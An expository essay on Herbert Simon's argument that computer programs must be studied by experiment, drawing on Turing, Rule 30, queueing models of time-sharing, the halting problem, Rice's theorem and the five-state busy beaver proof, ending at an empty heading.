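# Why designed programs surprise their designers: Herbert Simon's argument and the limits of predicting artificial systems

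## What it means for a program to surprise its designer

Herbert Simon, an American social scientist and a founder of artificial intelligence research, argued that designers often have to run their own programs and watch them to learn how they behave. This can seem odd, because a program only follows the instructions people wrote for it, so whoever wrote them should already know what it will do. The problem is easiest to see in a program small enough to work through by hand.

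In one program, each cell in an endless row is white or black, and a fixed rule colours the row below. A new cell is black when exactly one of two things is true: the cell above and to its left is black, or at least one of the other two cells (directly above, and above to the right) is black. If the first row has a single black cell, the first five rows are 1, 111, 11001, 1101111 and 110010001, with 1 for black and 0 for white. In *A New Kind of Science*, the physicist Stephen Wolfram writes the rule as one line of code. If a row is read as a binary number *a*, the next row is *a* XOR (2*a* OR 4*a*), where XOR gives a 1 wherever exactly one of two digits is 1, and OR gives a 1 wherever at least one is.

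The thousandth row of the Rule 30 pattern is 1,999 cells wide, and nobody has found a way to write it down without, in effect, working through the rows before it. The pattern has some regularity on the left, but much of the rest looks random. Wolfram (2019) recalls in *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes* that he at first assumed such a simple rule would produce a simple pattern.

### Programs, states and rules

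The mathematician Alan Turing (1950) described a digital computer as a store of information, a unit that carries out simple operations, and a control that takes the instructions in the right order. The program is a list of instructions kept in the store alongside the numbers it works on. A typical instruction is to add the number in one position to the number in another and put the result back. Other instructions send the machine to a different instruction if some position holds a zero. These let a short program repeat the same steps any number of times, so a program that fits on a page can take years to run.

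A machine's state is everything about it at one moment that affects what it does next. Turing's example is a wheel that clicks round through three positions, one a second, unless someone holds it with a lever. The wheel is deterministic because its present position and the lever together fix its next position. Turing observed that, given a table of such rules, one can predict all the later states. He also noted that tiny physical errors do not grow in these machines as they can in nature, where the displacement of one electron might decide whether an avalanche kills a man a year later. Chance and chaos of that sort therefore don't explain why programs are hard to predict. The number of possible states comes closer to explaining it, since the wheel has three and the computer at Manchester in 1950 had about 2 to the power of 165,000.

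In 1936 Turing had described a much simpler imaginary device, now called a Turing machine. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* defines it, the machine has a finite number of states and an endless tape divided into squares, each holding one symbol. It scans one square at a time. For each combination of state and scanned symbol, a table fixes what the machine writes, which way it moves and which state it enters. One of the encyclopedia's examples uses only two rules: in state 1, write 0, move right and go to state 2; in state 2, write 1, move right and go to state 1. Started on a blank tape, it writes 0101 and so on for ever. Most computer scientists accept the Church–Turing thesis, which holds that if a step-by-step method can compute something, some Turing machine can compute it too. If they are right, a proof that no Turing machine can do a task applies to every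 computer and programming language.

Rule 30 belongs to another family, the cellular automata, which John von Neumann and Stanislaw Ulam invented in the 1940s (Zwirn 2023, *Explaining Emergence*). A cellular automaton is a grid of cells that all update in steps by one fixed rule, which uses only nearby cells. In the simplest kind, each cell has one of two colours, and its next colour depends on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can be coloured in eight ways, and a rule lists the next colour for each. There are therefore 256 rules, which Wolfram numbered by reading each list as a binary number. Rule 30 is 00011110, while Rule 254, which only fills the page with black, is 11111110. Zwirn points out that you can't tell from the look of such lists which rules behave wildly and which are dull.

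A neural network is a large number of simple units joined by connections, each with a number called its weight. A unit multiplies each incoming signal by the weight on that connection, adds up the results and passes on a number that depends on the total. The weights determine what the network does with an input, such as which letter it identifies in a scrawl. No one sets them by hand. A training program runs the network on examples, measures the errors and adjusts the weights little by little to reduce them. According to OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), the company's researchers choose how training works but do not specify the resulting behaviours, and the weights number in the billions. Once training stops, the network is ordinary arithmetic, as deterministic as rule 30 unless its designers add a random choice.

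### Lovelace's remark and Turing's reply

The belief that a machine cannot surprise the person who instructs it is older than electronic computers. In the 1830s Charles Babbage began to plan the Analytical Engine, a mechanical general-purpose computer that he never completed, and in 1843 Ada Lovelace published notes on it. To head off exaggerated ideas of its powers, she wrote that the engine had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". Turing later added the word "only" when he restated this, and the objection is usually stated that way, as the claim that a machine can do only what we know how to order it to do.

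Lovelace's denial was about where ideas come from, not whether the operator would know the results beforehand. Elsewhere in the notes she remarks that nobody need have worked out a formula before the engine solves it, provided someone knows the series of operations. She even imagines inventing arbitrary laws and setting the engine to work on them to get numbers no one would otherwise have thought of obtaining, though she considered this little more than a philosophical amusement. She also denied that the engine could anticipate mathematical truths, but that no longer holds for computers in general. *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026) reports that in November 2026 a mathematician working with the AI model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture.

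Turing, who was defending the idea that machines might think, responded to the objection that a machine can never "take us by surprise". He wrote that "Machines take me by surprise with great frequency", because he calculated hurriedly and carelessly. He would assume, for example, that the voltage was the same at two points, and forget the assumption by the time the experiment was over. He expected critics to say that the surprise came from a creative act in his own mind and reflected no credit on the machine. He answered that finding something surprising takes the same mental act whether the source is a man, a book or a machine.

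The reply would be weak if it stopped there, and some critics have treated it as though it did. Bringsjord, Bello and Ferrucci (2001) called it "mysterious" at best in *Creativity, the Turing test, and the (better) Lovelace test*. In the encyclopedia summary that Mind Matters (2020) reprints, they grant that computers do things nobody intended, because people are not clever or careful enough or because the hardware fails, but deny that a computer has ever originated anything in this way. That is a fair objection to the story of the voltages.

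But Turing went on to say that philosophers and mathematicians are especially prone to a fallacy, the assumption that as soon as a mind has a fact, it also has all the consequences of that fact. He called this assumption very useful in many circumstances, but false. For example, anyone who knows long multiplication understands the instruction to multiply 3,540,675,445 by 7,076,345,687, a calculation Turing mentions elsewhere in the paper. The two numbers and the method determine the answer, but even a careful reader does not know it before working it out. Turing added that people who forget the assumption is false come to believe that there is no virtue in merely working out consequences from data and general principles. Simon later gave much the same answer to the same objection.

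None of this settles whether a machine can originate anything. In a 1951 BBC broadcast, Turing said he was inclined to credit a machine with originating something if its program led to an interesting result that nobody had anticipated. In *Computing Machinery, Surprise and Originality*, Sylvie Delacroix (2021) objects that Lovelace's notes never mention surprise, and that surprise and originality can each occur without the other. An unrecognised artist may break every accepted norm without startling anyone, and a person who follows instructions to the letter may astonish an audience. Delacroix seems right, and so a machine that originates nothing can still behave in ways its designer cannot foresee.

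### Three things "predict" can mean

A claim that nobody can predict a program is vague until we specify what they would have to predict. It may be the exact output for one input, such as the letter a handwriting-recognition program returns for a particular scrawl. It may be a property that holds for every input, such as that the program always returns a letter rather than getting stuck. Or it may be an average over many runs, such as the share of scrawls the program gets right.

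All three are easy for the Turing machine that writes 0101. Odd squares hold 0 and even squares hold 1, the pattern never breaks, and half the symbols are 1s. Rule 30 is also deterministic, but none of the three is easy for it. In 2019 Wolfram offered $10,000 for the answer to each of three questions about the column of cells running straight down from Rule 30's first black cell. Those questions match the three meanings fairly well.

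Wolfram asked whether finding the exact value of the *n*th cell of the column requires work that grows at least in proportion to *n*. Running the rule directly takes roughly *n*² cell updates. No one has found a much faster method or proved that none exists.

The question about a lasting property is whether the column ever settles into a repeating cycle. Rule 30 has a single input here, so the question covers every step rather than every input. The column does not repeat in the first billion steps, but running the rule longer can never prove that it won't, because a cycle might begin after a trillion. In 1986 Erica Jen proved that no two columns of the pattern can both become periodic. Her proof covers every row, including those no one will ever compute, but it does not extend to a single column.

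One of Wolfram's three questions is whether black and white cells turn up equally often in the long run. Of the first billion cells in the column, 500,025,038 are black, about 25,000 more than half. The number of heads in a billion tosses of a fair coin would typically differ from half by about 16,000, so the column resembles coin-tossing in this respect. One half is therefore a good forecast for the share of black cells in the next million, but nobody has proved that the two colors are equally frequent in the long run. According to *Rule 30*, a page by the amateur research project Wolfram · Collatz · Mahler, all three questions were still open in October 2026.

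### Surprises that care would prevent, and surprises that it would not

Turing's wrong guess about a voltage and everyone's ignorance of rule 30's thousandth row are both failures of prediction, but they have different remedies. Many surprises come from a mistake or from not knowing the rules, as when a programmer mistypes a line, forgets an assumption, or never sees the part of the program that someone else wrote. Turing gave an example in which only knowledge of the program was missing. He had put a small program on the Manchester computer, using only 1,000 units of storage, which answered any sixteen-figure number with another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from the replies to predict the answer to a number they had not tried. An outsider could not have predicted the exact output from the replies, but could have worked it out with a copy of the program and some patience.

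A designer who has made no mistake and knows every rule may still not know what a program will produce. Rule 30 has only eight entries, but someone who knows them all cannot tell from them what the thousandth row looks like. The result may not surprise them in the strict sense, because surprise requires an expectation that turns out to be wrong, as Wolfram's first guess did, and a careful designer who has not done the computation will have no firm expectation. Running the program still teaches them something they could not have learned by studying the rule more closely.

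Delacroix would call this trivial surprise, her term for surprise that comes from our limited ability to store and process data. She reserves "non-trivial" for encounters that make people question how they understand themselves or the world. This distinction is sensible for a study of creativity, but it is less helpful to someone who has to rely on a program, because it groups typing errors with consequences that no one could compute by hand.

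Ronald and Sipper (2001), in *Surprise versus unsurprise*, propose a test of surprise that is closer to what an engineer would want. It applies only to what Simon called artificial systems, things that people make or adapt to serve a purpose. A designer describes the parts and their local interactions in one language, and an observer describes what the whole system does in another. The observer must be "fully aware" of the design, which rules out surprise from ignorance. The system passes if the link between the two descriptions is still not obvious to the observer. Because people are easily surprised, the test depends on how hard the observer has to work to connect the descriptions.

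They illustrate the difference with two imaginary robots. One is a mail cart that follows lines painted on an office floor. Its engineer can rely on geometry to be confident in advance that it will visit every area and not get stuck. The other robot clears rubbish at night, and its control program comes from an evolutionary algorithm, which varies candidate programs and keeps the ones that do best. Its designer can tell the client that it clears an average of 72% of the items it finds, but cannot predict its exact output or explain the strange paths it takes to reach them.

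What counts as "not obvious" depends on the observer, since one engineer may find routine what puzzles another. Ronald and Sipper themselves expect some of the surprise to fade as a technique becomes familiar. Zwirn looks for a definition that doesn't depend on an observer, based on whether any method could reach a later step of a computation without passing through something close to all the steps before it.

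Neural networks are hard to place in any such division. Ronald and Sipper count them as passing the test, because an observer who knows every connection and every weight still cannot predict how the network will classify a new pattern "without exact computation". In one sense the designer knows all the rules, but knowing a list of billions of weights that no person wrote is different from knowing eight entries. Turing wrote in 1950 that the teacher of a learning machine would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", while still able to some extent to predict its behaviour. He contrasted this with ordinary computing, where the aim is to have a clear mental picture of the machine's state at every moment. Better ways of reading the weights might remove some of that ignorance, and some of it may be like the thousandth row. When a trained network does something unexpected,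 it is therefore often unclear at first which kind of surprise its designers have had.

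## Simon's argument that computers must be studied by experiment

Simon's argument comes from *The Sciences of the Artificial* (Simon 1996), first published in 1969 and now cited in its third edition, which began as lectures at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in the spring of 1968. Simon asked how there can be a science of things that people design. A falling stone could not have behaved differently, but a clock or a company would be different if its makers had wanted something else, so describing it may seem to reveal only what they wanted. Simon answered that no designed thing fits its purpose and surroundings perfectly. Where it falls short, its behaviour depends on facts that nobody chose, which people can investigate like any others.

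### The artifact as an interface

Simon argues that to judge whether an artifact will work, we need to know its purpose, its construction and where people will use it. A sundial is a better clock in Phoenix than in Boston, and it is useless in an Arctic winter. An eighteenth-century navigator needed a clock that kept time on a pitching ship to find his longitude, but a clock on a mantelpiece would not have needed much of the delicate machinery that made this possible. Simon calls the artifact's construction its inner environment and its surroundings its outer environment, and he describes the artifact as the "interface" where the two meet.

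This division often lets us predict what a thing will do without looking inside it. Someone who knows that Arctic animals prey on one another and hunt by sight can predict that many of them will be white, even knowing little other biology. An economist can often predict how a firm will change its prices after a new sales tax just by assuming that it tries to maximize profit. Things that work very differently inside can also do the same job. A device that counts to a thousand needs at least a thousand distinct states, which either a notched wheel or a row of ten switches can provide.

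Watching a perfectly adapted artifact would therefore teach us about its purpose and its surroundings but nothing about its insides. Real artifacts, however, have limits. Simon's main example is a controller for an electric motor, patented in 1919, which reverses the motor whenever the moving bed of a planing machine reaches the end of its travel. In ordinary work the motor follows the bed, and an observer learns only what the owner requires of it. If the owner requires a faster reversal than the motor can manage, the result depends on the motor's mechanical and electrical limits, and the observer starts to learn what they are. Similarly, a bridge is just a smooth, level surface to the people who drive across it, and they learn about its materials only when someone overloads it. Simon says that the properties of the inner system "show through" in such cases.

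The same reasoning applies to programs. When the demands on a program are easy to meet, its behaviour mostly reflects what its users wanted, so its designer learns more about the program from heavy or awkward demands.

### Two objections that Simon accepts

Simon agrees with the common claims that a simulation is no better than its assumptions and that a computer can do only what someone has programmed it to do. The second claim is the usual version of Lovelace's objection. He argues that people can still learn something new from a computer, and he gives two reasons.

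Simon calls it obvious that even when we have the right premises, it can be very hard to discover what they imply. This is essentially Turing's reply to Lovelace. Simon adds that all correct reasoning is "a grand system of tautologies", but only God can make direct use of that fact. His example is weather forecasting. Scientists already know the equations that govern the air at any one place, but they need a computer because the weather depends on a complicated starting point and vast numbers of variables that affect one another. Simon regards this as the method we use to solve two simultaneous equations, on a much larger scale. Engineers face the same difficulty when they know the laws that each component obeys but can't tell how the assembled components will behave.

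The other reason, which Simon considers more subtle, applies to systems that nobody understands well. We seldom want to predict everything about a system, and a model can leave out most of the detail and still be right about the few properties we care about, provided it includes whatever those properties depend on. Chemists knew a great deal about how substances behave before anyone had a theory of atoms, and engineers built safe bridges without a settled theory of elementary particles. Simon thinks artifacts are especially well suited to such simplified models, because often all that matters about a part is the job it does in the whole.

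Computers are Simon's extreme case. When a computer is working properly, its speed gives a few clues about its hardware, but almost everything else about its behaviour depends on how its parts are organised. Simon mentions von Neumann's work on how to build a reliable machine from unreliable components. The mathematics requires only the probability that each component works and a plan of the connections, so it is the same for relays, whose physics engineers know very well, as for nerve cells, which scientists understand much less.

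Simon disagreed with people who concluded from this abstractness that computer science would have to be a branch of mathematics. The world already contained many computers, most of them built on the same broad plan, and he thought people could study them "as we would rabbits or chipmunks", by finding out how they behave in different conditions.

### The argument in steps

Simon doesn't number his premises, but the chapter contains an argument of roughly this form:

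1. An artifact's behaviour depends on both its inner and its outer environment, and observers learn about the inner one mainly when the outer one pushes it to its limits.
2. A working computer's behaviour depends almost entirely on the organisation of its parts, so people can study it without waiting for the physics of its hardware.
3. Someone who knows all the parts and their rules may still be unable to work out what a large assembly of them will do.
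4. Someone who knows the whole program may still know too little about its outer environment, such as its users or the problems they give it, to predict how well it will perform.
5. For complex computing systems, nobody has yet had a theory good enough to overcome these difficulties.
6. Designers therefore have to build such systems and observe them to find out how they behave.

A being that could see every consequence of a rule at once would have no trouble with hard deduction (step 3), but ignorance of the outer environment (step 4) would still limit its predictions, because nobody can work out from a program alone how long its users will think between commands. Step 5 describes the state of the field. Simon doesn't prove that theory must fail, so his argument would be weaker wherever a good enough theory appeared.

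### Building time-sharing systems to see how they behaved

His main evidence is the history of time-sharing, which lets many people use one computer at once, each typing at a terminal. The computer runs one person's program for a short burst, sets it aside, runs the next person's, and later returns to the first if it has not finished. Scherr's MIT doctoral thesis, *An Analysis of Time-Shared Computer Systems* (1965), describes the university's Compatible Time-Sharing System (CTSS), which had about 250 users. Whenever CTSS switched programs, it had to copy the old one out of memory and the new one in. The processor did no useful work during this "swapping".

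The designer of such a system has to decide how long the bursts should last. Short bursts keep quick requests from getting stuck behind long ones, but they also require more swapping. Scherr tried several lengths in a simulation of 25 users taking turns. With two-second bursts, the average wait for a response was 7.3 seconds. With half-second bursts it rose to 10.7 seconds, because the extra swapping used up more time than the shorter turns saved. With ten-second bursts it was 8.1 seconds. The designer had full knowledge of the system, and the rule for taking turns is simple, but it is hard to tell from the rule alone which burst length is best.

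According to Simon, the designers of time-sharing systems had only fragments of theory to help them choose a design or predict how it would handle many users making separate demands. Most designs had serious deficiencies at first, and most performance forecasts were "startlingly inaccurate". The designers learned what they needed by building systems, watching them in use and modifying them in stages. Simon admits that theory might have made this unnecessary. "In fact it didn't," he writes, adding that he knew nobody closely acquainted with these systems who had very specific ideas about how it could have.

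Simon's claim is historical. If his account is accurate, engineers who had every reason to want good predictions failed to make them, but that doesn't show the predictions were impossible. The example also mixes two kinds of ignorance, since the designers could neither work out the effects of their own scheduling rules nor predict what the users would do.

### Programs that play games and prove theorems

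Simon's other examples are programs that play games or look for proofs of mathematical theorems. Some were only moderately large and much less intricate than the operating system of a big computer. According to Simon, programmers could not predict how well these programs would do because they knew too little about the "task environments", the enormous ranges of positions or possible proofs that the programs had to search.

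The size of the search explains why. If a chess player has 30 possible moves in each position, a program that looks four moves ahead must consider 810,000 lines of play, and one that looks six moves ahead must consider 729 million. Programmers therefore use heuristics, rules of thumb for skipping branches that look unpromising. How much work a heuristic saves depends on where the good moves or short proofs lie in the search, and programmers usually had to find this out by running the program and counting. Simon credits such experiments with guiding a series of advances in theorem proving, including the set-of-support principle, which amounts to working backwards from the theorem.

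Simon describes the problem as too little knowledge of the environment, but this ignorance differs from ignorance about the users of a time-sharing system. The rules of chess are short and complete, and every fact about which lines of play are worth searching follows from them. A programmer who doesn't know those facts has failed to deduce them, just as someone can know Rule 30 without having deduced its thousandth row. The same is mostly true of a theorem prover once it has its axioms, although which theorems people will want it to prove depends on the outside world. So these examples mostly support step 3, and time-sharing better illustrates step 4.

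### Each program as an experiment

In 1975 Simon and his longtime collaborator Allen Newell received the Turing Award, a major prize in computer science, and used their lecture to defend the same view. In *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, Newell and Simon (1975) described every new machine and program as an experiment that "poses a question to nature". They chose the word "empirical" over "experimental" because computer science, like astronomy and geology, has ways of observing that do not fit the usual picture of laboratory work.

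They also pointed out that computer scientists have an advantage over people who study animals. Because programs are designed, anyone with the code can relate their structure to their behaviour. If a theorem prover's search grows out of control when its designer had hoped it would not, nobody needs to build 100 copies and compile statistics to show this. The designer can find the flaw by inspecting the program after a few runs, then move on to the next attempt. This is a sensible account of programs that people write line by line, but it depends on the inspection being informative, which is harder to count on with a trained neural network.

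Most of the lecture is about what researchers had learned in this way. Newell and Simon's main example is the physical symbol system hypothesis. A physical symbol system is a machine that stores patterns standing for things and can create, copy, change and destroy those patterns. An ordinary computer is one, and they thought the human mind was another. According to the hypothesis, such a system has "the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". They said they knew no way to demonstrate this by logic, so people would have to judge it by the evidence.

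Newell and Simon compared this work to research on the germ theory of disease. Early followers of Pasteur picked a disease and looked for its germ. Similarly, AI researchers picked a task that seemed to require intelligence and tried to write a program that could do it. Each success counted as evidence that symbol systems are sufficient for intelligence, while psychological experiments on how people solve problems provided evidence on whether they are necessary. The comparison also shows that a law of this kind can be modest and still matter. Many diseases are not caused by germs, but the germ theory was a great discovery because doctors learned from it what to look for.

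One of the lecture's findings has not lasted. Newell and Simon observed that nothing in theory prevented a fast enough computer from playing good chess by brute force, searching huge numbers of positions with little selectivity. But studies of large searches had given only modest results, and they considered it one of the important empirical findings of computer chess research that brute force was much less promising than it had once seemed. They saw a rival approach in the strongest human players, who seldom consider more than a hundred branches and seem to rely on recognising something like 50,000 patterns. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, with the help of an enormous search.

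The experiments gave a fair picture of what programs could do on the computers of the time, but it was a mistake to treat them as a guide to what much faster machines would do. A theorem about chess would have held for faster machines too, so relying on experiment has a real drawback. Newell and Simon knew they lacked such theorems. They said that in most real-life domains researchers could learn only by trial how large the problems were compared with the abilities of their programs, and that this "may change".

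Simon was still defending experiment almost twenty years later. In an invited talk at a conference of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, Simon (1993) observed that the journal *Artificial Intelligence* had been drifting from articles that describe and evaluate programs towards articles that prove theorems about intelligence. He maintained that the vast bulk of what researchers understood about machine intelligence had come from building programs and examining how they performed. He saw a place for theory, but expected most of it, like theory in molecular biology or geophysics, to consist of broad generalisations, in this case about what successful programs have in common. "There are no 'Three Laws of Motion' of AI", he said, and he warned that formalising too much too early would hold the field back.

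Two years later, Simon (1995) published a long paper, "Artificial Intelligence: An Empirical Science", in *Artificial Intelligence*, the journal whose drift he had criticised. He cites it and the Turing Award lecture in the third edition of his book, where he takes up the possibility of an empirical science of computers.

### Whether theory caught up with time-sharing

The weak point in the argument is step 5, because a new idea can sometimes replace a great deal of trial and error. Newell and Simon give an example themselves. A chessboard has 64 squares, and 32 dominoes will cover it if each domino covers two squares. If two diagonally opposite corners are cut off, 62 squares remain, and the problem is whether 31 dominoes can cover them. Someone with "heavenly patience" could try every arrangement and find that none works. But the missing corners are the same colour, so the board now has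 two more squares of one colour than of the other. Since every domino covers one square of each colour, we can tell that the covering is impossible without trying any arrangements.

Something similar had already happened with time-sharing, at least for one important quantity. Three years before Simon's lectures, at the same university, Scherr found a simple formula for the average response time of CTSS. His model has *n* users, each of whom is either thinking or waiting. Thinking, which includes reading the last output and typing, takes *T* seconds on average. Each request then takes the computer an average of *P* seconds of work. The model leaves out everything about the system except how many users are waiting.

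If *j* users are waiting, the other *n* − *j* are thinking, and new requests arrive at (*n* − *j*)/*T* per second. As long as anyone is waiting, the computer completes 1/*P* requests per second. Over a long period, the number waiting must rise from *j* to *j* + 1 as often as it falls from *j* + 1 to *j*. The probability that *j* + 1 users are waiting is therefore the probability that *j* are waiting, multiplied by (*n* − *j*)*P*/*T*. Since all the probabilities add up to 1, we can use this relation to calculate *p*₀, the probability that nobody is waiting.

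The average response time, *W*, comes from counting requests in two ways. The computer is busy for a fraction 1 − *p*₀ of the time, so it completes (1 − *p*₀)/*P* requests a second. Each user makes one request every *W* + *T* seconds, so all of them together make *n*/(*W* + *T*) a second. In the long run these rates must be equal, which gives

*W* = *nP*/(1 − *p*₀) − *T*.

Scherr measured the formula's inputs on CTSS. He monitored 112 hours of weekday use between December 1964 and February 1965, during which users gave about 80,000 commands. On average, users spent 35.2 seconds thinking between requests, and each request needed 0.88 seconds of processing and 0.56 seconds of swapping. With these values, the formula gives an average response time of 2.2 seconds for 10 users, 4.1 seconds for 20 and 10.1 seconds for 30. This agrees with Scherr's remark that users noticed an increase from 20 to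 30 people on the system much more than an increase from 10 to 20. For 25 users, the formula gives 6.3 seconds, compared with 7.0 in his far more detailed simulation of CTSS. The formula's predictions were also close to his measurements of the real system.

Scherr called it "startling" that a model could leave out so much and still be accurate. The model leaves out burst lengths, priorities and program sizes, except as they affect the average swapping time. It also assumes that thinking times follow an exponential distribution, in which short times are the most common and longer ones are steadily rarer. The real thinking times had a different distribution, and about 12% of them were zero because a program had issued the next command by itself.

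Simon was therefore too pessimistic when he said he knew nobody with specific ideas about how theory could have helped. His account of what happened is easier to defend, because Scherr was modelling a system that other people had already built, with numbers he could get only by watching it run. Scherr wrote that the consistent behaviour of users "was not a foregone conclusion" and that he had to establish it. The formula made the deduction easy once he had measured the users, but it predicts only an average response time. To find out how widely response times varied, or how they depended on the length of a request, Scherr went back to simulation. He ran about twenty simulations, each covering eight hours of operation and taking ten to twenty minutes of expensive computer time.

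Models of this kind, known as queueing models, later became a standard tool. In 1978 Denning and Buzen, in *The Operational Analysis of Queueing Network Models*, called Scherr's work the first successful application of such a model to a computer system. Mathematicians had been developing the general theory of queueing networks since the 1950s, but Denning and Buzen report that it "lay dormant" in computing until 1971, when Buzen found fast ways to do the calculations. That same year, Moore showed that such models could predict response times on the University of Michigan's time-sharing system to within 10%. Many further tests confirmed that the models were accurate.

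This success puzzled the people who used the models, because the usual derivations rest on assumptions that real computers violate, such as that jobs are independent of one another and that the system's statistics stay the same over time. Denning and Buzen explained it by deriving the same equations from conditions that an observer can check. Some of the equations are little more than bookkeeping. If a device completes three jobs a second and each takes a tenth of a second, it must be busy 30% of the time, whatever the jobs are like. Others need an extra condition, such as that about as many jobs arrive as leave during the observation period. This is often nearly true, and when it isn't, the observer can measure the error.

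Denning and Buzen also distinguish between validating a model and using it to predict. To validate a model, an analyst measures how much work users request, puts the figures into the model and compares the results with the system's actual performance over the same period. To predict, the analyst must estimate the future figures, perhaps after someone has changed the system. Analysts usually assume that whatever they have not deliberately changed will stay the same. Denning and Buzen say this usually works, but warn that a change can have side effects.

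Scherr had seen such side effects at MIT. When a command became slower, people tended to use it less, and when the scheduler gave large programs low priority, they tried to write smaller ones. He also used his model to forecast the performance of a system that did not yet exist. He estimated that an extra processor for simple editing and filing jobs would cost less than a tenth of the monthly rent of CTSS and would let the system serve about 45 users as quickly as it served 30. This estimate assumes that users would work the same way with the new processor, which he could not test with the model.

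## Questions about programs that no general method can answer

Scherr's formula replaced a good deal of trial and error with a short calculation, but a result that goes back to Turing's 1936 paper shows that no theory can do the same for every question about every program. Unlike Simon's remark that designers lacked a good enough theory, this result is a theorem. It will hold however far computer science advances, though it is narrower than people often suppose.

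### A program that contradicts its predictor

Some programs halt, meaning that they finish, and others run forever, like the Turing machine that writes 0101. The halting problem is to find one algorithm that takes the text of any program and any input, and always correctly determines whether the program halts on that input.

Suppose someone has written such an algorithm and named it Predictor. We can use it to build another program, Contrary, which works like this:

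1. Contrary takes the text of some program *P* as its input.
2. It runs Predictor to find out whether *P* would halt if *P* received its own text as input. This is less strange than it sounds, because a program's text is just data. A spell-checker can check the file that contains its own code.
3. If Predictor answers "halts", Contrary enters an endless loop. If Predictor answers "runs for ever", Contrary stops at once.

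Now we give Contrary its own text as the input *P*. If Predictor answers that Contrary will halt, Contrary loops for ever, and if Predictor answers that Contrary will run for ever, Contrary halts, so Predictor is wrong either way. Contrary is only Predictor with a few ordinary lines added, so anyone who had Predictor could write Contrary, and therefore Predictor cannot exist.

A programmer could patch Predictor to handle this case, but someone could then build a new Contrary from the patched version. If the Church–Turing thesis is right, a faster or better-designed computer wouldn't help either.

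We can confirm that a program halts by running it until it stops, but running it can't show that it never will, because a program that has run for a year might still stop tomorrow. Wolfram's question about whether Rule 30's middle column ever repeats is difficult for a similar reason, since a column that hasn't repeated so far might start to later.

### Rice's theorem

In 1953 the mathematician Henry Rice showed that halting is one of many undecidable questions about what programs compute. What a program computes is the output it gives, if any, for each possible input. Two programs that always give the same outputs compute the same thing, however different their code. A property of what programs compute is non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't. Rice's theorem states that every non-trivial property of this kind is undecidable, so no single algorithm can tell correctly, for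 every program, whether the program has it.

For example, suppose a checker could determine whether any given program doubles every number it receives. We could then use the checker to solve the halting problem. To find out whether *P* halts on input *x*, we write a new program that takes a number *n*, runs *P* on *x*, ignores the result, and returns 2*n*. The new program doubles every number if *P* halts on *x*, and otherwise never returns anything. Checking the new program would therefore determine whether *P* halts on *x*. Since no algorithm can determine that in every case, the checker cannot exist.

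This method works for any non-trivial property that a program lacks if it never returns anything. Other properties, such as never returning an insult, hold for a program that never returns anything. To show that this property is undecidable, we make the new program run *P* on *x* and then return an insult. The new program never returns an insult exactly when *P* runs for ever on *x*.

Rice's theorem does not cover facts about a program's text, such as its length, or about how it runs, such as whether it finishes within a thousand steps, and some of these facts are easy to check.

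### What the theorems leave open

Turing and Rice ruled out a single algorithm that always gives an answer and is right about every program. A short program can still easily predict that the 0101 machine will never stop, and compilers make correct predictions about other programs every day. People sometimes read much more into the theorem than it states. *Why Machines Can't Be Moral* (2024), which argues from the halting problem to the moral limits of AI, does this when it describes computers as "inherently incapable of predicting the outcome of their algorithms before executing them".

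There may be a proof that a particular program halts or that it doesn't, and finding such proofs is a large part of computer science. A method can also cover many programs at once if it can return "don't know". A crude method runs a program for a million steps, then returns "halts" if the program has stopped and "don't know" otherwise. This method is never wrong, and a better one would also detect some of the programs that run for ever.

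Whether a program halts also becomes decidable when its time or memory is limited. To find out whether a program halts within a million steps, we can run it for that long. A computer with a fixed amount of memory and no further input has a finite number of states, and if it returns to an earlier state it must repeat itself forever. We can detect this by running two copies, one twice as fast as the other, and checking whether their states match at any point after the start. The question is still decidable for the Manchester computer, but with 2 to the power of 165,000 states, a match might not come within the lifetime of the universe.

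### How small the hard cases are

Very small programs can be difficult too, not just contrived ones like Contrary, which makes these theorems matter more in practice. One example is the busy beaver problem, which the mathematician Tibor Radó introduced in 1962. It considers every Turing machine with *n* states and two symbols, 0 and 1, each started on a tape full of 0s. Some of these machines run for ever. *S*(*n*) is the number of steps in the longest run among those that halt.

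Nobody can write a program that computes *S*(*n*) for every *n*. With such a program, we could tell whether any *n*-state machine halts from a blank tape by running it for *S*(*n*) steps, because a machine still running after that will never stop. The first four values are 1, 6, 21 and 107. Radó wrote in 1963 that the four-state case seemed "entirely hopeless at present". Allen Brady published a proof of the four-state value in 1983, and predicted in 1990 that no one would ever prove the five-state value.

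Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found a five-state machine that halts after 47,176,870 steps, although its table contains only nine instructions. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) proves that no other five-state machine runs longer before halting. The proof came from bbchallenge, an online collaboration in which most contributors have no academic post.

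There are about 16.7 trillion ways to fill in a five-state table, so the collaborators first had to shorten the list. They started with an empty table, ran the machine until it needed a missing entry, then branched into the different ways of filling that entry. This avoided counting machines separately when they differed only in instructions they never used. They also treated machines as the same if they differed only in the names of their states. This left 181,385,789 machines.

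They then ran each machine through a series of "deciders", programs that answer "halts", "doesn't halt" or "unknown". A machine's configuration is its state, its position on the tape and the tape's contents. Most of the deciders for machines that don't halt look for a set of configurations that includes the machine's starting point but none in which it halts. If every step from a configuration in the set leads to another one in the set, the machine can never halt. The set can include configurations the machine never reaches, so the decider doesn't have to work out exactly which ones it will visit.

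All the deciders failed on thirteen machines, which needed individual proofs. One of them, Skelet #1, behaves chaotically for more than 5.41 × 10⁵¹ steps before it settles into a repeating pattern, so nobody could have found the pattern by step-by-step simulation.

The whole proof is written in Coq, a program that checks every step of a mathematical argument. Coq confirms that the list leaves out no relevant machine and that the deciders' methods are correct. An anonymous contributor, mxdys, released the proof in the spring of 2024, and it now runs in about 45 minutes on 13 processor cores. According to *TMBR* (2026), BusyBeaverWiki's monthly bulletin on this research, contributors finished translating the proof into Lean, another proof checker, in July 2026, and one of them used the AI model Claude for most of the work.

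This result is consistent with Turing's theorem. The deciders and the thirteen separate proofs happened to cover every five-state machine, but nothing guaranteed that they would, and the same methods have not settled every six-state machine.

### Antihydra and the six-state problem

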